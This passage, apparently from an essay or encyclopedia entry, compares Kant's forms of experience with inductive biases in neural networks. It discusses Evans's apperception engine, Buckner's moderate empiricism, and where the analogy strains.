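The engine also fills in a particular shade of grey for the unseen sensor at each moment. Evans connects this with the philosopher Andy Clark's description of perception as "controlled hallucination". The description belongs to predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and corrects its model of the world when it is wrong. Those who consider the theory Kantian point out that, under it, what we perceive depends on what the brain brings to the data.

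The resemblance is real but limited, because the brain can revise its expectations when its predictions fail, while no experience could revise Kant's forms. Helmholtz is arguably a closer precursor than Kant, since he held that we learn to perceive space by noticing the effects of our own movements. Evans thinks successful predictions are a sign that one has found a coherent theory, but he denies that making sense of experience is only a matter of predicting it.

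### Buckner's moderate empiricism

Evans calls neural networks the heirs of empiricism and logic-based programs the heirs of rationalism, and he sees Kant as the philosopher who showed how to combine the two philosophies. The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks empiricism doesn't need to be saved by combining it with rationalism. His book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) connects recent progress in deep learning with older empiricist theories of mind.

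*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a critical commentary, identifies two main claims in the book. The first is that suitably designed and trained networks can explain a wide range of human and animal mental abilities, and the second is that the networks that do so resemble the minds certain empiricists described.

Buckner calls this design a domain-general modular architecture. It has separate faculties, such as memory and imagination, but none starts with knowledge of a particular subject. The same memory would store faces, melodies and routes, for instance, with no innate module for faces. New Books Network's *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* places the view between "blank slate" empiricism and innate faculties for specific domains, and lists Hume, the medieval philosopher Ibn Sina and Sophie de Grouchy among its sources.

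On Buckner's view, the need for an inductive bias is no objection to empiricism, since moderate empiricists denied that the mind has innate ideas of particular things, not that it has general abilities. Networks that learn a good deal of grammar without built-in grammar, or learn to recognise objects from a newborn chick's surroundings, support this view. But biases can be more or less general-purpose. Convolution assumes that position doesn't matter, which suits many kinds of photographs but is wrong for a table in which each column has its own meaning. An engineer who designs a network to suit a problem may therefore be supplying knowledge about that problem.

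Evans and Buckner disagree less than their labels suggest. Both want the most general biases possible, and apart from small additions, such as the order of the alphabet, Evans's engine has no knowledge of specific subjects. They differ over whether a learner should start with explicit concepts and rules. Evans's engine needs little data, which supports his view. Some networks develop something like rules through training, as Li and Webb's did with ABA and ABB patterns, and this supports Buckner's view, although those networks needed thousands of examples.

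### Where the comparison strains

Kant wanted to know what entitles us to apply concepts such as cause, whereas most research on inductive bias is about why a network learns one function rather than another. Researchers can explain this without showing that the network's predictions are justified. A simplicity bias, for example, may explain why a network predicts that a pattern will continue, but the network would make the same prediction even if the pattern were about to stop.

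Defenders of the comparison can reply that the proof about unordered transformers shows what any network of that design can or can't learn, rather than describing a habit. Evans similarly reads Kant as asking what any agent must do to make sense of its input, and he criticises scientists who treat this as a question about what babies are born with. The reply is fair, but it shows only that a learner must treat its inputs as ordered if it has to tell "A B" from "B A". It doesn't follow that whatever produced those inputs really happened in that order, which is the gap that Stroud found in transcendental arguments.

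Kant's forms also set conditions on all experience, while an inductive bias usually just ranks the functions that fit the data. A fully connected network has no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels, but it can learn one from enough suitable images. The comparison therefore works only for strict limits, such as a missing positional code. Most of the built-in structure that researchers study, including the simplicity bias, is a preference rather than a strict limit.

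Engineers choose architectures and replace them every few years, whereas Kant held that all human beings share the same forms. A Kantian can answer that different architectures meet the same requirement. Recurrent networks, causal masks and positional codes are all ways to keep track of order, and every network that learns about order needs one of them. This is right, but the need to keep track of order doesn't imply a single, infinite time, let alone Euclidean space. A Kantian can still keep these stronger assumptions by treating them as Friedman treats the principles of physics, as necessary within one framework but open to replacement, though this gives up Kant's claim that they hold for every human mind.

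The comparison also does not require a network to have experience. Kant's argument for the categories starts from someone who can call perceptions "mine", and we have no such starting point for a program that classifies photographs. Evans avoids this difficulty by defining experience as the unification of sensory input, so a program that meets the unity conditions counts as having experience. He admits that one could instead treat unity as necessary but not sufficient for experience. The weaker reading is safer, because his definition would grant experience to a short list of rules about two light sensors. Without the definition, the comparison can still cover what a system needs to represent lasting objects and events, which is a large part of what Kant discussed.

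Finally, an engineer can look at both the network and its data. The words in a document have an order, whether or not a transformer can detect it. A form can therefore be built into a network and also be true of the things the network represents, which is the possibility Trendelenburg accused Kant of neglecting. Kant could reply that the engineer's documents and computers are appearances in human space and time, so we learn nothing about things in themselves by comparing them. That reply defends his idealism, but it also means no experiment on a network could count for or against his idealism.
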